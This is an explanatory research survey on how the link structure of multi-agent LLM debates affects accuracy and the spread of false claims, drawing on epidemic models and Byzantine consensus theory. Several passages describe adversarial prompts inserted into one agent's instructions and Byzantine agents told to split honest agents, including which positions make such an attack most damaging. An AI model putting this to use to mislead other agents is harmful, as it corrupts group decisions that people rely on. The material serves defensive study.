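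The benchmark results give some support to a peak in accuracy at intermediate density. With GPT-4o agents on six benchmarks, average accuracy was 85.3% on a random graph, 84.5% on a chain and 82.2% on a complete graph. But the MMLU test had only 153 questions, and the agents answered 129 correctly on the random graph, 127 on the chain and 126 on the complete graph. The larger MMLU test with GPT-3.5 included a chain and a complete graph but no fixed graph in between. The chain scored 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than the complete graph with five, seven and nine agents, but each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

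*Cut the Crap* (2024) found a different order. It introduced AgentPrune, one of the pruning methods that Shen and colleagues scored, and used five GPT-4 agents on the same six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose with density, from 82.9% for a chain to 84.6% for a random graph and 86.6% for the complete graph.

Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, and they built a method called EIB-Learner on that idea. Their experiment doesn't test the recommendation, because they removed links at random. This varied the number of links but not whether they led to accurate agents.

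### The chain under attack

A second experiment by Shen and colleagues seems to contradict the first, in which the chain was the graph most resistant to errors. They inserted an adversarial prompt into the instructions of one GPT-4o agent and measured how far the group's accuracy fell. On simple graphs such as chains and trees (which branch like an organization chart), it fell by up to 11.8%. If they used their 153 MMLU questions and the figure is in percentage points, that is 18 questions.

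The two figures seem to contradict each other partly because they have different baselines. The 19% comes from comparing a chain with a complete graph, while the 11.8% comes from comparing a graph under attack with the same graph before the attack. A chain could lose 11.8 points and still be safer if a complete graph lost 25.

Two earlier attack tests included both the chain and the complete graph. *G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) attacked one of five agents on MMLU and reports large losses for both graphs, as high as 11.0%. In *Cut the Crap*, the complete graph fell from 83.1% to 78.4% when an attacker changed agents' prompts. The chain lost up to 20.8% across two kinds of attack, on prompts and on generated text. Even allowing for the mix of attacks, a loss that large is hard to reconcile with a chain that blocks half of all errors.

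The most likely reason is how each group chose its final answer. In *Cut the Crap*, the last agent on the chain decided alone, while the complete graph had an additional summarizer agent that read all the others and gave the final answer. An attacked agent at the end of the chain therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone. If the attacked agent were equally likely to be in any of the five positions and always answered wrongly, it would be last in a fifth of the debates. That alone would lower the chain's MMLU score of 82 by about 16 points, even if no false claim passed between agents. Most of the loss could therefore come from the rule for choosing the answer rather than from the links. The same difference in rules may have contributed to the complete graph's higher ordinary accuracy.

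The agent's position matters in the counterfactual experiment too, but TCTE averages over all positions. Suppose six agents form a chain, the last one decides, and an agent that receives a wrong answer passes it on half the time. Forcing agent 6 to be wrong always makes the group wrong. Forcing agent 5 does so half the time, and forcing agent 1 only once in 32. The average over all six is about one in three. A designer who knew only this average would badly underestimate the effect of an attack on agent 6 and overestimate the effect of one on agent 1.

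Shen and colleagues list three possible ways to choose the final answer (a majority vote, a designated agent or the last agent) but don't say which they used in the counterfactual experiment. In their GPT-4o experiments, a summarizer read the whole dialogue and gave the answer. If the chain under attack also used a summarizer, the last agent had no special power over the answer, and the summarizer read the attacked agent's messages directly, whatever that agent's position in the chain.

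A chain has another weakness that a summarizer only partly fixes. Agents 4, 5 and 6 receive the responses of agents 1 and 2 only if agent 3 passes them on, so a hostile agent 3 spreads its own claim and also blocks earlier agents' corrections. On the complete graph, the later agents read agents 1 and 2 directly.

Experiments on honest mistakes and lost messages measure the benefit of such extra routes. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) had agents repeatedly update a numerical value and added up the errors at each step. The total error on a chain was 1.77 times that on a star and 1.69 times that on a mesh, in which agents are widely connected. The proposed reason is that agents on a star or mesh average several estimates, so independent errors partly cancel. Averaging *k* estimates with independent errors of equal size divides the typical error by √*k*. A deviant agent's errors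 don't cancel, but averaging still dilutes them among the honest answers.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested how teams of agents cope when faults disrupt their messages. Teams with an additional branch coped better than teams in a sequence or hierarchy, but mainly when that branch carried the needed evidence to the final decision. The advantage was small if the fault struck before the branch had received the evidence. Similarly, an extra link would help most against a hostile agent when it carries a correct answer around that agent, and would do harm if it only exposed another agent to the hostile agent's messages.

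The choice of model could also affect the balance between these effects. The counterfactual experiment used GPT-3.5, while the attack tests mostly used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which may be better at recognizing a correction and so lose more from missing links. None of these experiments separates the model's effect from that of the other differences. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that for GPTSwarm, the system whose attack design Shen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues followed, results with adversarial agents and results with cooperating agents come from different settings, and that researchers should report them separately.

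## Can one graph be dense enough for accuracy and sparse enough to stop a false claim?

Shen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest at a moderate density, but their experiment can't show whether every debate has such a middle range. Niu and colleagues use theory to calculate how few links a group must have for a false claim to die out, and how many links an agent needs to be accurate. For some groups a range of graphs meets both requirements, and for others no graph does.

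### A false claim as an epidemic

The model uses the mathematics of infectious disease to track how one false claim spreads through the group. At any time, each agent is in one of four states. A susceptible agent has not received the claim. An exposed agent has received it but has not repeated it. An infectious agent asserts the claim, relies on it or passes it on as true. A corrected agent openly rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it. These states depend on what the agents write, so an experimenter can identify them from the transcript.

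| Change of state | Rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible to exposed | depends on neighbors | An infectious neighbor sends the claim |
| Exposed to infectious | σ | The agent adopts the claim |
| Exposed to corrected | ν | The agent rejects the claim without ever repeating it |
| Infectious to corrected | γ | The agent repeats the claim for a while, then gives it up |
| Susceptible to corrected | *c* | The agent checks the claim before anyone sends it |
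| Corrected to susceptible | ω | The agent loses the correction and can be misled again |

Two quantities summarize most of this table. The first is *q*, the chance that an exposure turns into adoption. An exposed agent adopts with probability σ/(σ + ν), so if it rejects claims twice as fast as it adopts them, the chance is 1/3. Checking in advance lowers *q* further, because in the long run an agent is unprotected for only a share ω/(ω + *c*) of the time. Multiplying the two fractions gives *q*.

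The second is τ, the exposure per link, which is the average number of times an infectious agent transmits the claim to a particular neighbor before giving it up. Agents that correct themselves sooner have a lower τ.

An infectious agent with *k* neighbors therefore misleads about *qτk* of them. If all agents have the same degree, this is also the factor by which the number of newly misled agents grows from one generation to the next. For other graphs, the invasion factor is

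$$R = q\,\tau\,\rho(A)$$

Here *A* is the adjacency matrix, a grid with a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 for every other pair, and ρ(*A*) is its largest eigenvalue, which measures how much the links multiply a claim per generation. In a star of six agents, an outer agent can pass the claim only to the hub, but the hub can pass it to five others. The links therefore multiply the claim by 5 over two generations, or by √5 (about 2.24) per generation, which is the star's largest eigenvalue. The ring's largest eigenvalue is 2, its degree, so a false claim takes hold more easily on the star even though the ring has one more link.

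If *R* is below 1, each generation of misled agents is smaller than the last, and a new false claim dies out early. If *R* is above 1, the claim can spread. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) estimated a similar factor for six agents answering questions over five rounds. Without any defense, the factor was 1.08 overall and 1.21 on graphs dominated by a few hubs.

A factor below 1 is a weaker guarantee than containment, which requires that no agent beyond the deviant agent's direct neighbors adopts the claim. When all agents have the same degree, one infectious agent misleads *R* others on average, they mislead *R*² more, and so on, for a total of *R*/(1 − *R*). That is about 1.8 agents for *R* = 0.64, but 24 for *R* = 0.96. The sum overstates the damage in a small group, where the claim soon reaches agents that have already encountered it. But it also assumes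 that the first agent eventually gives up the claim, whereas a deviant agent never does and can mislead its neighbors again whenever they lose the correction.

### Enough opinions for a majority

If stopping the claim were the only goal, the designer would remove as many links as possible. To represent the benefit of links, Niu and colleagues use a separate calculation with no false claim in it. Each agent forms its own opinion, reads one from each of its *d* neighbors, and adopts the majority view of these *d* + 1 opinions. Every opinion is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and the errors are independent. A coin toss settles ties. The agent's accuracy is then

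$$Q(d) = \Pr[\text{more than half are right}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[\text{exactly half are right}]$$

With *p* = 0.65, one opinion is right 65% of the time, a majority of three 71.8%, and a majority of five 76.5%. A sixth opinion doesn't improve accuracy, because it turns correct majorities into ties exactly as often as it turns wrong ones into ties. In a group of six, a complete graph is therefore no more accurate than one where each agent has four neighbors.

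The minimum degree *k*\* is the smallest degree that reaches the designer's target accuracy. For *p* = 0.65 and a target of 90%, fifteen or sixteen opinions give 88.7% and seventeen give 90.1%. One of the seventeen is the agent's own, so it needs sixteen neighbors, and *k*\* = 16.

### The range between the two limits

Every agent must have at least *k*\* neighbors. The largest eigenvalue of a graph is never smaller than its average degree, and the average degree is never smaller than the lowest degree. So for any graph that meets the accuracy target,

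$$R \geq q\,\tau\,k^{*}$$

If *qτk*\* is 1 or more, no graph can meet both requirements. If it is less than 1, a graph in which every agent has exactly *k*\* neighbors meets both, provided that such a graph exists, and it has the lowest *R* of all the graphs that are accurate enough. Among graphs where every agent has the same degree *k*, the feasible ones satisfy

$$k^{*} \leq k < \frac{1}{q\tau}$$

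Niu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 agents, *p* = 0.65, a target of 90% and τ = 0.12. They vary how easily agents adopt the false claim.

| Chance of adoption *q* | Upper limit 1/(*qτ*) | *R* at degree 16 | Degrees that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 25 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | 1.28 | none |

In the first case, the claim can't take hold on any graph, because even the complete graph has a degree of only 31, so the designer only has to consider accuracy. In the second, each agent can have up to 24 neighbors. In the third, an agent needs 16 neighbors for accuracy but can have only 12 if the claim is to die out, which would give it an accuracy of 87.1%. Once *q* reaches about 0.52, no number of neighbors meets both requirements, and the designer has to make the agents more skeptical or accept a lower accuracy target.

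This middle range differs in kind from the one in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy in the calculation never falls as links are added, so the range is set by a minimum degree for accuracy and a maximum degree for safety, not by a peak in accuracy.

### How firm are the limits?

The value τ = 0.12 is hard to reconcile with debate, because it means that an agent repeating the claim exposes a given neighbor to it only about once in eight episodes. In a debate, every neighbor reads the whole message, so an agent that repeats the claim for even one round exposes them all. If each reading counts as one exposure, τ is at least 1. The upper limit in the example would then fall from 25 to 3 for *q* = 1/3, and sixteen neighbors would be safe only if fewer than one exposure in sixteen misled the reader.

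The minimum degree is also open to question, because it is meant to make each agent's own answer accurate enough, and most debates only need the group to be right. If the 32 agents in the example voted on their independent first opinions, with no links between them, the majority would be right 95.8% of the time, well above the target. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer a sparse debate to a plain vote unless each agent has to act on its own answer.

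Real agents also read one another more than once, so on a ring, opinions from farther away can arrive secondhand in later rounds. The calculation allows only one reading of direct neighbors. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents judging whether 448 claims from a fact-checking site were true. Each agent had two to six neighbors and up to ten rounds. After each round, a formula combined each agent's verdict with its neighbors', weighted by confidence. When an agent's own verdict counted three times as much as a neighbor's, accuracy with GPT-4o rose from 79% with two neighbors to 85% with six. If three independent opinions (an agent's own and two neighbors') gave 79%, seven would give 88%. With GPT-3.5 the gain was smaller, from 75% to 78%.

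These gains are uncertain, since Han and colleagues report only that their standard errors were below nine points. But the benefit should be smaller than the calculation predicts if agents share mistakes or if opinions spread around the ring anyway. Han and colleagues also warn that denser graphs make agents more likely to settle on a wrong answer with high confidence, which a majority of independent opinions rarely does.

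### Does a message weaken when it has more readers?

So far, a new link adds exposure without weakening any other link. Niu and colleagues also consider a sender with a fixed budget of exposure, *b*, which it divides equally among its neighbors. An agent with *k* neighbors then exposes each of them *b*/*k* times, and the total is always *b*. The invasion factor becomes

$$R = q\,b$$

for any graph in which every agent has someone to send to. Density drops out of the threshold. With *b* = 1.8 and the same three values of *q*, *R* is 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, whether each agent has eight neighbors or thirty.

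The distinction comes from epidemiology. *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (Gómez, Arenas and colleagues, 2009) compared a disease that an infected person can pass to every neighbor at each step with one that spreads through a single contact per step. The graph's largest eigenvalue sets the threshold for the first disease. For the second, the corresponding eigenvalue is always 1, so the graph doesn't affect the threshold.

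A fixed sender budget would suit agents that contact their peers one at a time, but not debate, where an agent can send a message to another reader without taking anything away from the first. Readers may have a limited budget of attention, though, so an agent that reads five messages may give each one less weight than an agent that reads two. If every reader divides a fixed amount of attention equally among the messages it receives, the links into each agent have a constant total weight, and the threshold again doesn't depend on density.

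Some evidence suggests that readers divide their attention among messages, though not completely. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a similar epidemic model to five agents that passed around a random codeword. The fitted chance that one link transmitted the codeword in a round was 0.92 on a one-way chain, where an agent reads at most one other, and 0.37 on the complete graph, where it reads four. The second figure would have been 0.92 if attention were not divided and 0.23 if it were divided completely. Going from one message to four increased the total influence on a reader by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 4. However, agents have no reason to object to a codeword, so repeating one may have little to do with believing a claim.

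The share of peers that hold a view also predicts well whether an agent will take it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the opinions of everyone else in the group and asked them to choose between two positions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted most of the results:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m + h)]\right\}$$

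Here *P* is the chance of choosing the first position, *m* is the share of agents that hold it minus the share that hold the other, *h* is the model's own leaning, and β is the strength of the pull toward the majority. The formula uses shares rather than numbers of peers, which supports the idea of a divided budget. But *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports that the strength of the pull depends on group size, so the share is probably not the whole explanation. Agents in both studies were choosing between opinions, so they couldn't check who was right.

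If agents respond to the share of their messages that make a claim, cutting links has a drawback that the epidemic model leaves out. Fewer agents hear a deviant agent directly, but it supplies a larger share of what each of them reads. On a ring of six agents, it supplies one of the two messages that each of its neighbors reads. On a complete graph of six, it supplies one of five, and readers that compare all five can outvote it.

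How much this matters depends on how an agent's chance of accepting a claim rises with the number of peers endorsing it. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast, such as tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and measured how likely the agent was to accept it too. The response was S-shaped, so a few endorsements had little effect but a few more made acceptance likely. Mistral-7B had an even chance of accepting a plausible forecast with about two endorsements, a borderline one with about five, and an implausible one with about ten. At these rates, an agent would have close to an even chance of accepting a borderline claim if half of its messages endorsed it, as on the ring, and a much lower chance if a fifth did, as on the complete graph. The comparison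 is rough because peers that had not accepted the forecast were silent in this test, while in a debate they would give other answers.

With an S-shaped response, neither *q* nor ρ(*A*) reliably predicts whether a claim will spread. One exposure might almost never mislead an agent, so *R* would be far below 1, yet several agents repeating the claim together could still start a cascade. Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated this with groups of 30 agents, where each agent's response depended on the share of its neighbors that believed the claim. On graphs with the same average degree, the claim reached 67% of agents when an agent's neighbors were also linked to one another, and 43% when links were mostly random. The eigenvalue would not rank the graphs this way, because every agent on the clustered graph has the same degree, which makes its eigenvalue the smallest possible for that average degree.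 A ring of larger neighborhoods may therefore be a worse barrier than the theory implies, although these results come from two small models.

### What the simulations add

The threshold describes average growth in a large group, so Niu and colleagues also ran 21,000 simulations with 32 agents. The simulated agents followed the model's transition rates and did not use language models. A run counted as a cascade if at least seven agents repeated the claim at some point.

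With fixed exposure per link and *q* = 1/3, cascades occurred in 4.6% of runs at degree 16 (*R* = 0.64) and 19.6% at degree 30 (*R* = 1.20). With *q* = 2/3, they occurred in 26.6% and 58.4% of runs at the same degrees. More links made cascades more frequent, but the frequency did not jump as *R* passed 1. Below *R* = 1, the claim sometimes reached many agents by chance, and somewhat above it, the claim still died out in most runs.

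The fixed sender budget kept *R* constant, as the theory requires, but the frequency of cascades still differed between graphs. With *q* = 2/3, *R* was 1.2 at every degree, yet the frequency ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%. The threshold concerns only the early growth of a claim. How many agents the claim finally reaches also depends on how much the neighborhoods of misled agents overlap and how many susceptible agents remain.

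### Six copies of grok-4.3

To test the model on real agents, Niu and colleagues used six copies of grok-4.3, a language model from xAI. They wrote 36 two-answer tasks about fictional situations, so that agents could not rely on what they already knew. Each agent received a private report on the right answer, with the report's reliability printed next to it. The six reliabilities (0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90) rotated among the positions from task to task. They then made one agent repeat a false answer. Any agent that read this answer was told that its reliability was 0.80.

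Each agent decided once, when the false answer first reached it. If it accepted the false answer, it passed that answer to its neighbors in the next step. If it chose the right answer or said it was unsure, it sent nothing. All 36 tasks ran on three graphs up to the first step, and 12 of the tasks continued until the claim stopped spreading.

| Graph | Degree | Immediate neighbors misled | Share of exposed neighbors misled | Final share misled of the other five |
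|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Four neighbors each | 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Complete | 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The first result seems to support the theory strongly. Adding links did not change how easily a neighbor gave in, so the number of neighbors misled rose in proportion to the degree. The deviant agent misled more neighbors in the complete graph than in the ring in 24 of the 36 tasks, and fewer in none.

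But the one third follows directly from the printed numbers. In all 420 decisions, the model went with the more reliable report. Agents with a private reliability of 0.74 or 0.78 accepted the false answer, those with 0.80 said they were unsure, and those with the other three reliabilities kept the right answer. The reliabilities rotated evenly, so any neighbor had a two-in-six chance of being an agent that accepts the false answer. Multiplying that chance by 2, 4 and 5 neighbors gives an expected 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 neighbors who accept it.

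The final column follows in the same way. On the two denser graphs, the claim reached both of the less reliable agents wherever it started. The original false agent was one of these two in a third of the tasks, so the average number misled was 1.667 out of five, or one third. On the ring, the claim did not spread if it started between two agents that rejected it. The reported average of 0.200 fits a ring where the two less reliable agents sit side by side, so that one can relay the claim to the other. If they had been apart, the same rule would have produced 0.133.

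Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tests whether the model follows instructions and does not estimate how often agents would spread errors spontaneously. The experiment confirms that the program delivered messages as intended and that grok-4.3 can compare two numbers. It doesn't show how readily a persuasive false argument spreads, or whether each message has less influence when an agent reads more of them. On the four-neighbor graph, the arrangement implies that an agent read two copies of the false answer at once in four of the twelve full runs. The agent still did not accept the false answer, because its rule compared reliabilities and did not add them up.

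The experiment also provides little evidence about the threshold. With one exposure per link and *q* = 1/3, *R* is 0.67 on the ring but above 1 on both denser graphs, where the claim should therefore have been able to grow. It stopped after two agents because those two always gave in and the others never did, whereas the theory assumes that all agents are equally likely to give in.

The experiment also did not measure the benefit of links. Every private report was correct, regardless of its printed reliability, so an agent that ignored its peers would always have been right. A test of the feasible range would need debates that include both the false claim and agents that sometimes start out wrong and can learn from their neighbors.

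### Refutations that nobody receives

The most serious omission is that the model doesn't let corrections spread. An agent that rejects the claim enters the corrected state and no longer spreads the claim, but its rejection has no effect on its neighbors. On the six-agent ring, even if agent 4 had a complete refutation of agent 1's claim, agents 3 and 5 would be just as likely to adopt the claim as if agent 4 were silent.

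This determines in advance how links affect the spread of a false claim. An additional link can only help the claim spread, because the benefit of links appears only in the separate calculation of accuracy, where there is no false claim to refute. Neither half of the theory includes the main objection to sparse debate, that a missing link may block the correction.

Including corrections could change the result substantially. Take 32 agents with *qτ* = 1/3, and suppose that each of a reader's other neighbors has a one-in-five chance of posting a refutation, which halves the reader's chance of adopting the claim. Each additional neighbor then multiplies that chance by 0.9 on average, and

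$$R(k) = \frac{k}{3} \times 0.9^{\,k-1}$$

This is 0.60 with two neighbors, 1.29 with ten, 0.90 with twenty and 0.44 on the complete graph. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a middle density could be the most dangerous. A sparse graph would be safe because few agents hear the claim, and a dense graph would be safe because nearly everyone who hears the claim also hears the refutation.

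Visible disagreement seems to make a model less likely to follow a majority. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) always showed a model the answers of six other agents but varied how many agreed. In one test, Llama3-70B followed the agreeing agents in 69.9% of cases when all six agreed and in 32.6% when only three did. If each agreeing agent had persuaded it independently, halving their number would have lowered the rate only to about 45%. The remaining difference may come from the three agents that disagreed.

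Corrections may still be weaker than false claims. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work by Qu and colleagues in which models were easier to mislead than to correct. Peers who agreed on a wrong answer changed a model's answer for the worse more often than peers who agreed on a right answer changed it for the better. If corrections spread in the same way as claims but with a lower *q*, they would need a denser graph to take hold. At some densities, a false claim could then spread while a correction died out, so removing links would help only if it stopped the claim as well.

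*How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026) models a contest in which some agents always push the truth and others always push a falsehood. On well-connected graphs, the side whose agents have more links in total tends to win. If all agents have the same number of links, that is the side with more agents, and adding links equally for everyone favors neither side. Sparsity does not change this much as long as the graph remains well mixed. The outcome changes when the graph splits into tight groups with few links between them, because each group then settles the contest separately, and a correction that wins in one group may never reach the next.

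## When is a lying agent outvoted rather than contained?

In the epidemic model, an extra link can only help a false claim spread. If agents compare the messages they receive, extra links can also help defeat the claim by bringing in more honest answers, so that the liar is outvoted rather than contained.

### One liar among six agents

The following arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from a published study. Six agents face a yes-or-no question. Agent 1 always gives the wrong answer. The other five are honest, and each independently starts with the right answer with probability *p*. After one exchange, each honest agent adopts the majority answer among its own and those it read, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

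On the ring, agents 2 and 6 each have three answers to compare: their own, one from an honest neighbor and the liar's. They end up right only if both honest answers are right, which has probability *p*². Agents 3, 4 and 5 compare three honest answers and need at least two of them to be right, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The average over the five honest agents is

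$$A_{\text{ring}} = \frac{2p^2 + 3(3p^2 - 2p^3)}{5} = \frac{11p^2 - 6p^3}{5}$$

On the complete graph, every honest agent sees all six answers. If four or five of the honest answers are right, they form a majority. If exactly three are right, the liar's answer makes it a three-three tie. Each honest agent is therefore right with probability

$$A_{\text{complete}} = p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10\,p^3(1-p)^2$$

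| *p* | Ring, liar's two neighbors | Ring, other three | Ring, average | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.648 | 0.533 | 0.510 |
| 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.784 | 0.666 | 0.683 |
| 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.896 | 0.794 | 0.840 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.972 | 0.907 | 0.955 |

The ring is better for weak agents and the complete graph is better for strong ones, with the two equal near *p* = 0.66. At *p* = 0.8, the average agent on the ring is slightly less accurate than if it had read nothing. Reading other agents improves accuracy only above *p* = 0.83 on the ring and above 0.73 on the complete graph.

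The harm done by the liar is the average rise in accuracy when a sixth honest agent replaces it. This rise is (4/5)*p*²(1 − *p*) on the ring and 5*p*³(1 − *p*)² on the complete graph. At *p* = 0.8 the two are equal, at 0.102, so the complete graph is more accurate there only because each agent reads more honest answers. Below 0.8 the liar does more damage on the complete graph, and above 0.8 it does more on the ring.

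The ring also concentrates all the damage on the liar's two neighbors, which are right 64% of the time at *p* = 0.8, while the other three agents are right 89.6% of the time. If each agent acts on its own answer, a designer may care more about the accuracy of those two neighbors than about the average accuracy.

If the group settles its answer by a vote, the choice of graph hardly matters. At *p* = 0.8, a vote among all six agents after the exchange is right 80.9% of the time on the ring and 80.8% on the complete graph. A vote on the first answers, before any exchange, is right 84.0% of the time. More exchanges also shrink the complete graph's lead in average accuracy. If the agents keep exchanging answers until nothing changes, the average honest agent is right 79.3% of the time on the complete graph and 78.2% on the ring. When the first answers split three to three, each honest agent tosses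 its own coin, and the liar's fixed vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

All this assumes that honest agents make independent mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes, each would be right with probability *p* on both graphs, so neither the liar nor the links would affect their accuracy. Copies of one language model probably fall between these extremes.

### What agreement requires

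The calculation gives probabilities for one simple liar, whereas researchers in distributed computing look for guarantees that hold against the worst possible liar. They call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including telling different neighbors different things. The honest agents have to reach agreement without knowing which agents are Byzantine.

Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, define the task for yes-or-no inputs. All honest agents must give the same output, that output must be the starting answer of some honest agent, and they must finish in finite time. With *N* agents, of which up to *B* are Byzantine, a procedure that always succeeds exists if and only if

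$$N \geq 3B + 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa \geq 2B + 1$$

The second condition is about the connectivity κ, the smallest number of agents whose removal splits the graph into separate parts.

A group of three agents is too small to resolve conflicting reports when one agent may be lying. Suppose agent 1 tells agent 2 "yes" and agent 3 "no". When agents 2 and 3 tell each other what they heard, their reports conflict. Neither can tell whether agent 1 lied to one of them or the other is lying about what agent 1 said. With four agents, there are enough honest reports to resolve the conflict.

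Connectivity matters because agents without a direct link have to pass messages through others. If κ is at least 2*B* + 1, any two agents are joined by at least 2*B* + 1 routes that share no intermediate agents. The sender can send a copy of its message along each route, and the receiver can accept the majority version. As *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains, each Byzantine agent can corrupt at most one route, so at least *B* + 1 good copies outvote at most *B* bad ones.

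Tolerating one Byzantine agent requires a connectivity of 3, but a ring has a connectivity of only 2 because removing two agents can split it. In a group of six, each agent therefore needs at least three neighbors, which takes at least nine of the 15 possible links, a density of 3/5. Adding the other six links wouldn't let the group tolerate a second Byzantine agent, because that would take at least seven agents.

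In larger groups, the density required depends on how many liars the designer expects. With one liar among twenty agents, each agent still needs only three neighbors, so the network uses 30 of the 190 possible links, a density of 0.16. With six liars, the most that twenty agents can tolerate, each agent needs thirteen neighbors and the density rises to 0.68.

These requirements are stricter than most debates need, because the program pastes the same text into every reader's prompt, so a liar can't tell its neighbors different things. Khan and colleagues prove that under this restriction each agent needs only 2*B* neighbors and the network needs a connectivity of only ⌊3*B*/2⌋ + 1. For one liar both numbers are 2, so a ring is enough.

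They illustrate this with a ring of five agents, only one of which is faulty. Agent 1 sends agent 4 a message by two routes, one through agents 2 and 3 and the other through agent 5. If agent 3 alters the message, agent 2 notices, because agent 3's transmissions reach both its neighbors, and tells agent 1. Agent 1 can't tell whether agent 3 is faulty or agent 2 is making a false accusation. But the faulty agent must be one of those two, so agent 1 can trust whatever it receives through agent 5.

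A ring of debaters has enough links to tolerate the liar in principle, but the debaters don't use the procedure that would let them do so. In Khan and colleagues' procedure, agents know the whole graph, forward every message with a record of its route, and repeat this for each possible set of faulty agents. Agents in a debate instead read their neighbors' answers and write a new one of their own, which is why the liar's neighbors did so badly in the calculation.

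Even a perfect procedure may settle on the wrong answer. If some honest agents start with "yes" and others with "no", either output satisfies the definition.

### Discarding the highest and lowest values

A simpler method works when the agents are agreeing on a number. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) analyzes an algorithm in which each agent sorts the values it receives, discards the *f* highest and the *f* lowest, and averages the rest with its own. Here *f* is the largest number of Byzantine agents the designer wants to tolerate.

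Suppose *f* = 1 and an agent holding 20 receives 18, 22 and 50. It discards 18 and 50, averages 20 with 22, and moves to 21. A plain average of all four values would have moved it to 27.5. The filter removes a liar's value if it is extreme, and any that survives must fall between values from honest agents, so it can't pull the receiving agent outside their range.

Vaidya and colleagues prove that each agent needs at least 2*f* + 1 incoming links, because the filter removes 2*f* messages. On a ring with *f* = 1, each agent would discard both messages it receives and keep its own value forever.

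Having enough neighbors isn't sufficient. Six agents can have three neighbors each in two ways. Both arrangements group the agents into two trios and have nine links and a connectivity of 3.

In the first design, each agent has links to all three members of the other trio. Let one trio start at 10 and the other at 40, with *f* = 1. Agents in the first trio receive three 40s, keep one of them, average it with their own 10 and move to 25. Agents in the second trio receive three 10s and also move to 25. If one agent in the first trio lies and sends 100, the agents in the second trio discard the 100 and still move to 25.

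In the second design, each agent has links to the other two members of its own trio and to one partner in the other trio. An agent at 10 receives 10, 10 and 40. It discards the 40 and one of the 10s, and stays at 10. The trios never agree, even with no liar in the group, because every agent discards its only message from the other trio as a possible lie. This is the six-agent case of an example in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012).

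The second design lacks robustness. A graph is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least *r* neighbors outside that group. In the second design, every agent has only one neighbor outside its trio, so the graph is only 1-robust. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that the filter works if the graph is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than *F* Byzantine neighbors. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes this stricter requirement as the tradeoff for a procedure that is practical to compute.

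In *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, Lee and Panagou (2025) find the fewest links that give a graph of *N* agents the highest possible robustness, *N*/2 rounded up. For six agents the maximum is 3, just enough for *F* = 1, and their construction uses 11 of the 15 possible links. The first design above has only nine links and isn't 3-robust, yet it meets Vaidya and colleagues' exact condition for one Byzantine agent. The two extra links cover the harder case where the group contains several liars but no honest agent has more than one as a neighbor.

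### Do language models reach the agreement that theory allows?

The theorems say that a suitable procedure exists. They don't say that agents will follow it when a prompt merely asks them to agree.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this on the complete graph with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. Even without a Byzantine agent, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model succeeded much more often than the smaller one (67.4% against 15.8%), and groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% against 33.3%).

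Warning the agents about possible liars also lowered their success rate, although no liars were present. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs without the warning and 59.1% with it. Success fell further when Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. The groups usually failed by running out of time and rarely ended on a corrupted value.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, added filters to the same game. They used fifteen honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and a growing number of Byzantine agents. In each round, the honest agents saw only the previous round's proposals. The Byzantine agents had instructions to split the honest agents by pushing toward the top or bottom of the range.

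In theory, fifteen honest agents on a complete graph can agree despite up to seven Byzantine agents. The unfiltered agents often failed to agree well below that limit. In one set of tests, Anand and Pappas used either two or four Byzantine agents and three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The honest agents all ended with the same number in 17 of 60 trials. When a program removed the *B* highest and *B* lowest proposals before the agents read them, the honest agents agreed in 59 of 60.

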